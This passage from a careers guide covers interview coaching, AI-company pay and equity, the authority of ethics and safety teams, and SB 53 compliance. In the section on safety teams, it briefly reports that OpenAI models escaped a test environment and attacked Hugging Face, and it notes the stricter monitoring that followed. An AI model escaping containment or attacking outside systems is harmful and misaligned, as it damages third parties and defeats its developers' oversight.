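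How much coaching undermines the interview depends on whom it helps. In the made-up figures below, candidates are either sincere or indifferent, and the last column gives the share of successful candidates who are sincere. If s is the share of candidates who are sincere, and a and b are the pass rates for sincere and indifferent candidates, that figure is

s × a ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

| Situation | Sincere candidates | Pass rate if sincere | Pass rate if indifferent | Sincere among those who pass |
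| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coaching | 70% | 60% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Coaching helps only the indifferent | 70% | 60% | 50% | 73.7% |
| Coaching helps both | 70% | 80% | 50% | 78.9% |
| Coaching helps both, and more indifferent people apply | 50% | 80% | 50% | 61.5% |

Without coaching, the interview raises the share of sincere people from 70% of applicants to 87.5% of those who pass. When coaching helps only the indifferent, the share among those who pass is barely above 70%. In the last row, the interview still helps, but high pay has attracted so many indifferent applicants that nearly two in five of those who pass don't care about the mission. A company in that position might protect its culture more by changing who applies than by making the interview harder.

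Coaching doesn't prove that someone is insincere. Many engineers are more used to describing projects than feelings, and Bloomberg reported that candidates are sometimes surprised by how much introspection the interview requires. A shy person who has turned down lucrative work on principle may need practice to talk about it.

The stock question is easier to fake because the candidate only has to say yes. The question about a moral quandary concerns something that happened, so the interviewer can ask what the candidate gave up, who disagreed and what they would now do differently. A referee might also confirm the story. But this question favours people who have faced a dramatic choice at work, and a recent graduate may not have.

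A good test of the interview would be to follow new hires for several years and check whether those with high scores were more willing to delay a product or raise an unwelcome concern. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else seems to have published such a study.

### What an applicant can truthfully say

An applicant who would hate to lose the money can say so and still answer the question about stock well. They might say that they would be upset because they had been counting on the shares to buy a house, but would still support the decision if the company had good evidence that its next model was too dangerous. They could also say what evidence would persuade them. This answer is more informative than claiming to feel fine, and less likely to seem rehearsed. An interviewer who shares the bias that Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa found may still reject them.

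Honesty doesn't require an applicant to volunteer every opinion. The designer can discuss unfair hiring software without mentioning that she thinks fears of extinction are overblown. If the interviewer asks her directly, she might say that she is unsure how likely extinction is and explain why present harms seem more urgent to her. Google DeepMind tells candidates that it values intellectual honesty and that they should say when they aren't sure. The mathematician has more to lose by hiding her view, since she would then have to work with people who believe she agrees with them. If she cannot give a truthful reason for joining, considering the arguments for staying outside may be more useful to her than practicing for the interview.

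When asked about a moral quandary, a candidate is safer telling a small true story than a grand one. For example, they could describe telling a client that a test result was worse than the sales team had promised, and admit that they waited a week too long to do it. They should leave out names and confidential details, because an interviewer may reasonably wonder whether someone who reveals a former employer's secrets would later reveal Anthropic's.

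Anthropic describes its interviews as a two-way conversation, so candidates can ask the company a version of the stock question, namely when it last gave up money for safety. Axios mentions two possible answers. Anthropic lost government contracts after it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and it limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. It isn't clear that either decision cost the company money overall. The Claude app reached number one in the US app store charts after the dispute with the military.

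## Weighing pay and equity

Pay affects who applies for a job, and therefore whom an employer can choose from. Economists call extra pay that makes up for something unpleasant about a job, such as danger or night shifts, a compensating wage differential. People also ask for more to do work they think is wrong and accept less to do work they think is good. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned so much partly because their professions were disreputable.

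Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, put the idea in a simple model. A worker takes a job if

w − c − θ × m ≥ u

where w is the wage, c is the cost of the effort, m is how immoral the job seems, θ is how much this worker minds doing such work, and u is what the worker could get elsewhere.

Suppose five equally good engineers would each want $200,000 for a job that raised no moral questions. The first thinks a certain AI company protects the public and would work there for $160,000. (For her, m is below zero, which goes beyond the original model.) The second and third have no opinion of the company and still want $200,000. The fourth is uneasy and wants $260,000, so for him θ × m is $60,000. The fifth thinks the company is reckless and wants $500,000. If the company pays all its engineers equally, it can hire the first three for $200,000 each. To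 hire the fourth as well, it must pay everyone $260,000. Nobody could then tell from the first engineer's salary that she would have accepted $100,000 less.

### Experiments on work that people think is wrong

Swiss wages fit the model. Schneider and colleagues asked people to rate the morality of industries such as weapons manufacturing and tobacco wholesaling, then compared the ratings with wages from a national survey. After adjusting for differences such as age and experience, they found that wages were 14.8% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, roughly the typical difference between industries. When research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis chose a second list of industries, the premium was 7.4% or 9.1%, depending on who did the rating. Industries that people disapprove of may differ in other ways, so these figures can't show that conscience causes the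 premium.

To isolate the cause, the researchers created small labour markets in a Zurich laboratory in 2017. The 240 participants first played a game in which they could lie about a die roll to earn more, possibly at the expense of a donation for malaria treatment. The researchers classed the 27.5% who lied for gain as less concerned about morality. Groups of six then competed for work over 15 rounds by naming the wages they would accept, and a computer hired those who asked for the least. The job was to advise a stranger on which of ten options to choose. In 12 markets the advice was honest. In the other 28, workers had to recommend the one option that earned the stranger nothing and reduced the donation, and say that it would save the most children.

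In the dishonest markets, the less concerned participants asked for work 90.6% of the time and the more concerned ones 61.6%. This gap grew over the rounds, even though the people who stayed out could see others making money. In the honest markets, the two groups behaved alike. Dishonest work paid an average of 2.58 Swiss francs more than honest work, for which wages settled near 2.90 francs.

In the earlier experiment, people who refused the dishonest job could prevent some harm, because some positions then stayed empty. In 2023 Schneider and colleagues removed this reason to refuse in an experiment with 354 new participants, where four jobs were done in every round, by simulated workers if necessary. In the immoral version, workers sent strangers a false statement about gun deaths and moved donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun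 controls. They could give up 0.20 francs of their pay to move less money. In the moral version, they sent a true statement and moved money the other way, and could give up the same amount to move more.

Someone who cared only about results should have wanted both jobs equally, since they could do some good in either. But in the immoral version, the more concerned participants asked for the job 79.4% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the less concerned. One participant left the experiment and gave up the earnings, despite knowing that this would not change the final donations. Over the last five rounds, immoral work paid 0.95 francs on average, 1.59 times as much as moral work.

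Workers in the immoral job paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time. Across the moral and immoral jobs, the more concerned workers took the costly option in 40% of cases and the less concerned in 16%. When more concerned people avoided the immoral job, they left it to others who were less likely to reduce its harm.

The participants were mostly students competing for a few francs. They largely agreed about what was wrong, with only 11.6% thinking it ethical to move money to the National Rifle Association. People disagree far more about whether working for a frontier AI company is wrong.

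### Lower pay for work that people think is good

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that some people will give up pay for work they value. A research review by Schneider and colleagues describes a field experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in which a firm got substantially more applicants when it advertised its work as socially oriented. Hu and Hirsh (2017) found that people would accept lower salaries for more meaningful work. Krueger, Metzger and Wu, in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, found that sectors and firms with better environmental ratings paid less, even for the same occupation. Early comparisons of non-profit and for-profit wages gave mixed results, partly because workers who are otherwise alike are hard to find.

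When some people see a company as protective and others see it as reckless, its admirers apply in greater numbers and would accept lower pay. People who think it is reckless stay away or ask for more, so the company has fewer potential critics to choose from. People who don't care either way go where the pay is best.

In the 2023 experiment, disapproval raised wages for immoral work, whereas moral work paid about the same as neutral work. This hints that disapproval affects pay more than approval does. If that holds for AI, a company would lose people who think it reckless more reliably than it could save money on people who admire it. In the example of the five engineers, however, an offer as high as $500,000 would attract all of them, so pay would no longer screen anyone out. The company would then have to use interviews to find out who believed in its mission.

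Scarce skills and plentiful investor money could explain the high pay at frontier AI companies, so the pay doesn't show that people think the work is immoral. A better test would be to describe the same job at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to a sample of engineers and ask each engineer the lowest pay they would accept at each company. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Pay inside and outside the companies

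Much of the pay at frontier AI companies comes as shares. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. A few very large grants to star researchers can greatly raise such an average, so an ordinary recruit should not expect that much.

The table compares research jobs, using advertisements and official scales. The amounts leave out shares, which only Anthropic offers.

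| Employer | Job | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Researcher studying the inner workings of models, 2025 advertisement | $315,000 to $560,000 a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research scientist or engineer, 2025 advertisements | £65,000 to £145,000 a year |
| US government | Top of the General Schedule, the main civil service pay scale, 2025 | $195,200 a year |
| US universities | New postdoctoral researcher on the National Institutes of Health scale, 2025 | $62,232 a year |
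| MATS, a non-profit | Research fellow, summer 2026 | $15,000 for twelve weeks, plus housing |

The bottom of Anthropic's range is about $120,000 above the General Schedule's maximum. The comparison is rough because San Francisco is expensive, many universities treat the health institutes' scale as a minimum, and a fellowship is not a permanent post. Even so, an ethics-minded researcher who chooses public service over Anthropic may give up more than half their salary, not counting any shares.

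### What Anthropic's listing did for its staff

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. In Fortune, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, estimated that employees held $232 billion in total, or roughly $44 million each. The numbers that Cameron took from the company's filings give almost the same answer. Employees held about 1.8 billion options, at an average price of $2.91, and about 1.1 billion other share awards:

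1.8 billion × ($83.00 − $2.91) ≈ $144 billion

1.1 billion × $83.00 ≈ $91 billion

($144 billion + $91 billion) ÷ 5,300 employees ≈ $44 million

The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* gets an average of $44.5 million per employee by valuing every award at the full $83 and dividing by 5,400 employees. Subtracting the roughly $5 billion employees must pay to use their options would hardly change the result. A bigger uncertainty is who holds the awards. Such totals often include former staff, which would make the average too high, and leave out shares employees already own outright, which would make it too low.

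Even if the average is right, it describes few employees. Hill, an investment firm, estimated that 598 employees, not counting the founders, held at least $100 million each (Fore, 2026, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*). They make up 11% of the staff and would hold at least a quarter of the $232 billion. Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, Cameron reports. The other 2,500 or so would then have $10 million or less, and the median employee would have about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

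The average is an even worse guide to what a recent hire holds. At least 5,000 of the 5,300 employees joined after late 2023, and options priced at $2.91 date from when the company was worth far less. Someone who now accepts a grant of $1 million at $83 a share gets about 12,000 shares and, under a typical vesting schedule, owns none of them for the first year. The Jerusalem Post, citing only unnamed experts, gives a higher estimate of $10 million to $35 million for people hired in the past two years. That estimate would put nearly the whole staff above $10 million, which contradicts Hill.

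Employees also could not turn most of this wealth into cash at once. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price changes while they wait. It closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell to $87.64 two trading days later and was around $105 a week after that.

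### The cost of leaving at three dates

The employee in the earlier example has 4,800 shares, worth $100 each at the start, that vest over four years with a one-year cliff. The table shows what the employee gives up by resigning at each of three dates if the share price is still $100 or has risen to $400.

| Resigns after | Shares kept | Shares given up | Value given up at $100 | Value given up at $400 |
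| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 months | 0 | 4,800 | $480,000 | $1,920,000 |
| 14 months | 1,400 | 3,400 | $340,000 | $1,360,000 |
| 30 months | 3,000 | 1,800 | $180,000 | $720,000 |

The last two columns overstate the cost of leaving, because the employee would have to keep working to earn those shares. The value of one more year is a more useful measure. After either 14 or 30 months, an employee who stays another year earns 1,200 more shares, worth $120,000 at the lower price and $480,000 at the higher one. If the next job pays $100,000 less in salary and gives no shares, leaving a year early costs $220,000 or $580,000 before tax.

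At ten months, the cliff matters most because two more months would bring 1,200 shares, worth $120,000 or $480,000. Someone who learns something alarming in month ten has a strong reason to keep quiet until month twelve, and by then the company may have released the model.

If the share price rises fourfold, an employee who leaves gives up four times as much money but also keeps four times as much. After 30 months, they keep $1.2 million at the higher price, compared with $300,000 at the lower one. At either price, the shares still to come would add 60% to the value of those they already have, down from 243% after 14 months. If people judge money in proportion to what they own, time served may weaken the incentive to stay more than a rising share price strengthens it, although rent and debts don't grow with the share price. Companies can also restore the incentive with new grants.

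With options, the amount an employee gives up by resigning depends on how far the share price has risen above the exercise price. If both are $100, the employee gives up nothing. If the shares rise to $400, each option is worth $300, and resigning after 30 months means giving up $540,000.

### Whether shares bend judgement

An employee with a lot of unvested stock has two motives to believe that the company is behaving well. Their future pay depends on its success, and concluding that they should leave would be uncomfortable. Without lying to anyone, they might ask for stronger evidence of danger at their own company than they would at a rival. An employee who holds shares and worries about a product launch must also consider that speaking up could lower the value of colleagues' shares.

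Nobody seems to have measured this at a frontier AI company. Anthropic's own structure does include a safeguard against financial interest. According to its registration statement, a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees can elect and remove most of its directors. Staff receive a special class of shares with votes on a few matters and no financial value, but they still have a financial interest in the company because they also own ordinary shares or hope to.

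*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which they pledge to donate equity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at roughly $53 billion. That is about 2.3 matching shares for each pledged share, which implies that longer-serving staff pledged around two thirds of the stock.

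A pledge weakens an employee's selfish motive for wanting a high share price, since they won't spend the money, but it can also create an unselfish one. With a three-for-one match, each dollar added to the price of a pledged share brings charities four dollars, and an employee who thinks the money will save lives may be even more reluctant to harm the company. Someone who has pledged half their shares also still has a personal financial interest in the other half. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but Canelakes notes that the filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

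Tender offers, in which a private company arranges for employees to sell some of their shares to investors, also reduce the problem. An employee who has sold enough to pay off a mortgage depends less on the next grant. But these sales normally cover only vested shares, so unvested shares remain as strong a reason to stay as before. The company also decides when to hold the sale and who can take part. Some exit terms can put vested shares at risk too, as OpenAI's once did.

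Wealth may free people to act on their principles. Someone with $10 million can resign without worrying about rent. Jacob Coxon quit before all his shares had vested. In the 2023 experiment, workers in markets with higher wages more often paid to reduce harm or do extra good. Schneider and colleagues suggest that higher pay made the moral choice easier to afford, but they looked for this explanation after seeing the result, and the choice cost only 0.20 francs.

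On the day Anthropic listed, the journalist Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff would leave. It is too early to know, since many cannot sell most of their shares until spring. Even then, departures alone won't show whether the shares had been holding back people with concerns, because rich people also leave to rest or start companies. Anthropic could learn more from its own records by comparing resignations and internal objections just before and just after employees' first vesting date. If people raise more concerns after that date, the shares were probably keeping some of them quiet.

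An applicant can take steps before joining to weaken the financial pull to stay. If they can live on the salary and treat shares as worth nothing until they vest, a rise in the share price won't commit them to a more expensive life. They can also list what the company would have to do for them to leave, and show the list to a friend who owns none of its shares. Before signing, they should ask how often shares vest, whether there is a cliff, how long after leaving they could exercise their options, and whether the company would still match a donation if they resigned.

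## Judging how much authority an ethics or safety team has

Someone with an offer from an ethics or safety team needs to find out whether the team can change what the company releases. Published principles are a poor guide, because a company can pay thoughtful people to write good advice and then ignore it. Better evidence comes from people who have worked on such teams, how companies later treated those teams, and releases the companies held back.

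### Interviews with ethics staff

The most detailed study is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila. It draws on the 25 interviews mentioned in the background section and on about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars the researchers attended in 2022. They contacted more than 150 people. Many refused, often because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who agreed would not let Ali record them. The paper gives all participants false names.

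Participants mostly found product teams friendly, but ran into trouble when their advice threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time, money and staff, and ethics workers usually had no authority to require a change. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said nobody was hostile, but teams would tell her they had no time because they had to launch. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model. Participants had better experiences with teams that asked during the design stage, when it was still easy to change direction.

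Ethics staff also struggled to measure their results. Companies judged employees by a few main targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and a harm that never happened doesn't show up in either. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong. Engineers who received fairness tools asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and there was often no answer in the law or in research.

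Kate, another participant, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This approach should work well when fixing the problem also pleases customers, as with a speech recogniser that misunderstands some accents, but it is much less useful against a harmful feature that sells.

Frequent reorganisations made this harder. James had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff relied on persuasion, so each reshuffle could separate them from the colleagues they had spent months winning over.

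With no formal process for stopping a launch, responsibility fell on whoever noticed the problem. Dave had started the ethics work at his previous company and left because he expected to become its whistleblower, with no protection. Many participants thought people from marginalised groups carried most of this risk. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said the people most invested in the work tended to come from such groups and felt they had to speak up. She also described having to respond politely to hostile reactions because of her position.

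The study can't show how much greater the risk is for them. About half the participants were white and only a dozen or so were not, and the researchers did not compare promotions or dismissals. The refusals could also have skewed the sample in either direction. Someone bound by a non-disclosure agreement might have had a worse experience, or might just have had a more cautious employer.

Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about their companies' ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six replies are too few to generalise from, but an applicant could easily ask the same question.

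### Policies that don't affect products

Ali and colleagues explain their findings with the idea of decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977. In a school, for example, a head teacher can announce a reform but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

Decoupling has two forms. A company may separate policy from practice by promising to test every model for bias and not doing it. Or it may run every test, file the results and release the models unchanged, so that it follows its policy to no effect. Outsiders will find the second form harder to detect because the paperwork is genuine. The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that this form had become more common, partly because demands for transparency make an ignored policy look like a moral failure.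 It is also common where results are hard to measure, as they are in AI ethics.

Nobody has to intend any of this. A chief executive may sincerely want fair products and still pay product managers bonuses for launching on time. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The figure doesn't show what share of their recommendations were not implemented.

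### Studies since 2023

Ethics work has since become more routine. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, companies often tested for fairness only after a public scandal or because one employee kept pushing for it. In studies published after 2023, many participants described established testing procedures, and some teams checked their training data for bias while still deciding what to build. At some companies, good documentation counted towards employees' performance targets, which would have helped several of the people Ali interviewed.

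However, Deng and colleagues found that staff often lacked training and support from their organisations. In finance, human resources and healthcare, companies tended to make fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it, which is a clear case of decoupling.

Most of the 161 studies in the review used interviews, and only two were controlled experiments. Employees may now describe their work in more approved language without doing it very differently. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells AI, although they report many unflattering findings.

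No comparable interview study of safety staff at frontier AI companies seems to exist. Most public information about safety teams at these companies comes from disputes, so it rarely covers the teams that work smoothly.

### Telling a serious office from a symbolic one

*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to judge an ethics office. It defines ethics-washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting closely enough in line with it. The definition excludes the company's motives because outsiders can observe conduct but not intentions. A company that behaves terribly but never advertises its ethics isn't ethics-washing under this definition.

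They argue that an ethics office is symbolic if it has no power inside the organisation. They take their account of power from a 1971 theory by David Hickson and colleagues, which sets three conditions. An office must meet all three to some degree.

| Condition | What it means for an ethics office | What an outsider could look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It copes with uncertainty | It influences decisions whose effects nobody can predict well, such as whether a model is safe enough to release | Requirements it has set for research teams |
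| It is hard to replace | It combines ethical and technical expertise that the company cannot easily find elsewhere | Members' qualifications, and tasks no other team does |
| It is central | Its work connects with that of other teams, and the company's main work would quickly suffer without it | Projects that need its approval, and approvals it has refused |

Google's outside ethics council met none of these conditions. Google announced it on 26 March 2019 to advise on hard questions such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid, would have met four times a year and could only make recommendations. People inside and outside Google objected to some of the members. The company dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment, and continued its research as before.

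Centrality is the most useful of the three conditions for an applicant, but it can understate a team's importance. A company could close its internal audit department and see no slowdown in production for months, yet few people would call auditors symbolic. Ethics staff who prevent slow harms, such as a gradual loss of privacy, may look dispensable for the same reason. A rule that no model ships without the team's approval makes the team central immediately, because closing the team would block every launch until somebody changed the rule.

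A company can be ethics-washing even if its ethics office has some power. Biddle and colleagues describe three kinds of office for which this is true. One is too small for the organisation it is supposed to monitor. Another enforces its principles except when a deadline is close. The third has come under the control of people it should restrain, so it insists on proper consent forms for research while helping to hide misconduct.

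They suggest asking companies about this directly. They think a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer, and that a refusal is some evidence that the office is for show. That inference seems too harsh for a single unanswered email, since large companies leave many letters unanswered. It is more reasonable when the company is trying to recruit the person asking.

Biddle and colleagues think an ethics office becomes powerful when the company needs it to satisfy customers, regulators, or influential insiders such as major investors and hard-to-replace employees. Legal duties may be the most lasting source of this power, because customers and investors can lose interest.

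### Closures and dismissals

Companies have repeatedly closed ethics and safety teams or lost the people who led them. In every case in the table, some of the work continued elsewhere.

| Date | What happened | The company's explanation | Where the work went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 and February 2021 | Google lost Timnit Gebru and then dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the two leaders of its ethical AI team | It had accepted Gebru's resignation (she says it fired her), and Mitchell had broken its rules by moving confidential files | The team continued under Marian Croak, a Google vice president |
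| March 2023 | Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven | The closure was part of wider job cuts, and the company said it was still investing in responsible AI | Its Office of Responsible AI, and staff in product teams |
| November 2023 | Meta split up its Responsible AI team | It wanted the staff closer to the development of its products | Most people moved to its generative AI group |
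| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, ten months after announcing it, when both leaders resigned | It would integrate the work more deeply across its research | Other research teams |

Jan Leike, one of the two Superalignment leaders, wrote when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He went on to lead similar research at Anthropic.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety with research under a new vice president. Around the same time, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic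 risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. Both accounts say that separate senior staff now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objects that no single team now assesses all the risks together, which matters if, for example, a model is slightly worrying in several areas at once. Jain might still do this if she has the time and staff to combine the assessments.

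Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is also moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles legal and policy matters. The organisation, which campaigns for whistleblowers, describes fears that the team will lose access and independence. In Donig's scheme, distance from engineers is a warning sign. But Google's lawyers can presumably stop a launch, and a team that works beside them might gain some of that authority.

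Meta's explanation fits what Ali's participants wanted, because ethics staff who work in a product team can get involved earlier. But they may find it harder to object if the manager who sets the launch date also writes their performance reviews. Whether a closure weakened the work depends on whether anyone kept the power to say no, and companies rarely announce that.

The most recent dismissals are still in dispute. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive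 information". The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that they followed the working norms of the time and that the company had encouraged staff to draw on outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

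Both sides could be partly right. A written policy can be clear while everyday practice is much looser, and an employee who follows the practice can then be disciplined whenever the company decides to enforce the policy. This would also be decoupling, and individuals would again bear the risk. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without seeing the internal files.

### Releases that companies held back

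Companies have also restricted products on ethical or safety grounds. In 2019 OpenAI waited nine months to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division, worried about racial and gender bias, had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. Google had also blocked features that analyse emotions, Microsoft had limited software that imitates voices, and IBM had refused a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system. Panels of executives or other leaders made the decisions at these three companies. The details came from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had reason to choose flattering examples, but the companies did give up business.

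The clearest recent case is Astra, an OpenAI model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra down and that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is a threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also paused some internal work on the model to put stricter safeguards in place, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

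*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A company that only wanted to look careful could have published a statement at much less expense. The slowdown was fairly short, though. AFP reported in October that an engineer had used Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

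It is harder to tell how much the safety staff contributed to this. They presumably ran many of the tests, but OpenAI announced the pause as a company decision, just after a public security failure that would have alarmed any management. The pause also came about a week after the reported end of the Preparedness team. The framework could evidently still slow a model down, whatever had happened to the team, but OpenAI began rewriting it that month. The new version might be stricter, but because OpenAI writes its own limits, it can also loosen them when a model gets close to them.

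Safety staff may have more influence on ideas than on individual launches. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term "pacing", which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees then popularised. OpenAI used the term in the title of its August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and fired Wang within two months.

Anthropic also limited access to Mythos for safety reasons, and again the public doesn't know who inside the company pressed for it. Quieter successes are probably missing from the record. If an ethics adviser persuades a team to drop a feature at the design stage, there is no delayed product for journalists to report on. Several of Ali's participants described cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature.

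### Questions to ask before accepting

An applicant can ask who a team reports to, what its budget is, whether it can delay a launch and how it has used that power. The table applies these questions to the OpenAI staff who assess catastrophic risks, whether or not they still count as a Preparedness team.

| Question | What is public | What an applicant would still need to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
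| Whom does the team report to? | The leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety | Can Jain take a disagreement to the board, or does it stop with the executives responsible for research? |
| What is its budget, and who can cut it? | The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs | How many people run the risk assessments, and can another team take their computing time before a launch? |
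| Can it delay a launch? | Under the 2025 version of the framework, an internal safety group made recommendations and the company's leaders decided | Does the rewritten version let anyone in safety stop a release without the leaders' agreement? |
| When did it last do so? | OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 | Who proposed that, and when did leaders last overrule a similar request? |

An applicant should ask what budget a team received last year as well as what the company has promised it. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time, but Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never got anything close to that.

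On the public evidence, this team isn't symbolic by the standard of Biddle and colleagues, since OpenAI's safety rules slowed a major model to the company's real disadvantage. But the team may still get its way only when management already agrees with it. The answer about overruled requests would help most in judging this, because a team that has never been overruled may have avoided the difficult disputes.

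The hiring manager has an interest in describing the team as influential, so it helps to ask other people the same questions. A product manager may be able to name the last change the team required, or may never have heard of the team. Former members can speak more freely if their exit agreements allow it. Current staff may have to keep launch details confidential, but they can usually say how long the last delay lasted and whether the person who asked for it still works there.

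## Working in compliance or policy

Compliance officers can sometimes cite a law to delay a launch, which most ethics teams can only do by persuading a product manager. The job includes making someone responsible for each legal duty and tracking deadlines. The lawyers Gray and Noveroske list tasks for companies' chief lawyers, including setting up the required reports and entering the filing dates in a calendar. The law firm Nelson Mullins tells companies to start by listing every model they have trained or modified and estimating how much computing power each one used.

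The computing estimate matters because SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law took effect in January 2026 and deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

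### One duty, from the law to the finished document

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company covered by these rules must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its own "frontier AI framework". The framework is a separate public document in which the company explains how it tests for these risks and what it does about them.

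The compliance officer starts with the framework. If the company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, she turns the promise into a list of tasks. Researchers supply the test results, security engineers describe how they protect the model, and product managers state its intended uses. She then has to check that the evidence applies to the right model. Researchers may have tested a version from three weeks earlier, and somebody must decide whether training since then has made the results out of date.

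She drafts the summary and the lawyers look for things to remove. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Many companies put the whole report into the system card, a long technical document published with a model, so several teams may edit the same page.

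SB 53 does not require any particular person to sign an AI company's transparency report, so the company can choose who approves it. The company's framework must still describe the internal governance that makes sure the company follows the framework. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to certify its accounts personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

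Anyone who supplied facts can object to the wording, but the law gives none of them a veto. Suppose the biological tests were inconclusive and a vice president changes the summary to read that they "showed no significant risk". The researcher who ran them can block that sentence only if the company's procedure requires the researcher's approval. (SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers.)

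If the sentence is materially false, the company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). The same maximum applies if the company breaks its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the company will struggle to show good faith if the compliance officer's records include an email from the researcher explaining why the sentence was wrong. Putting an objection in writing may be the most useful thing a junior employee can do in this process.

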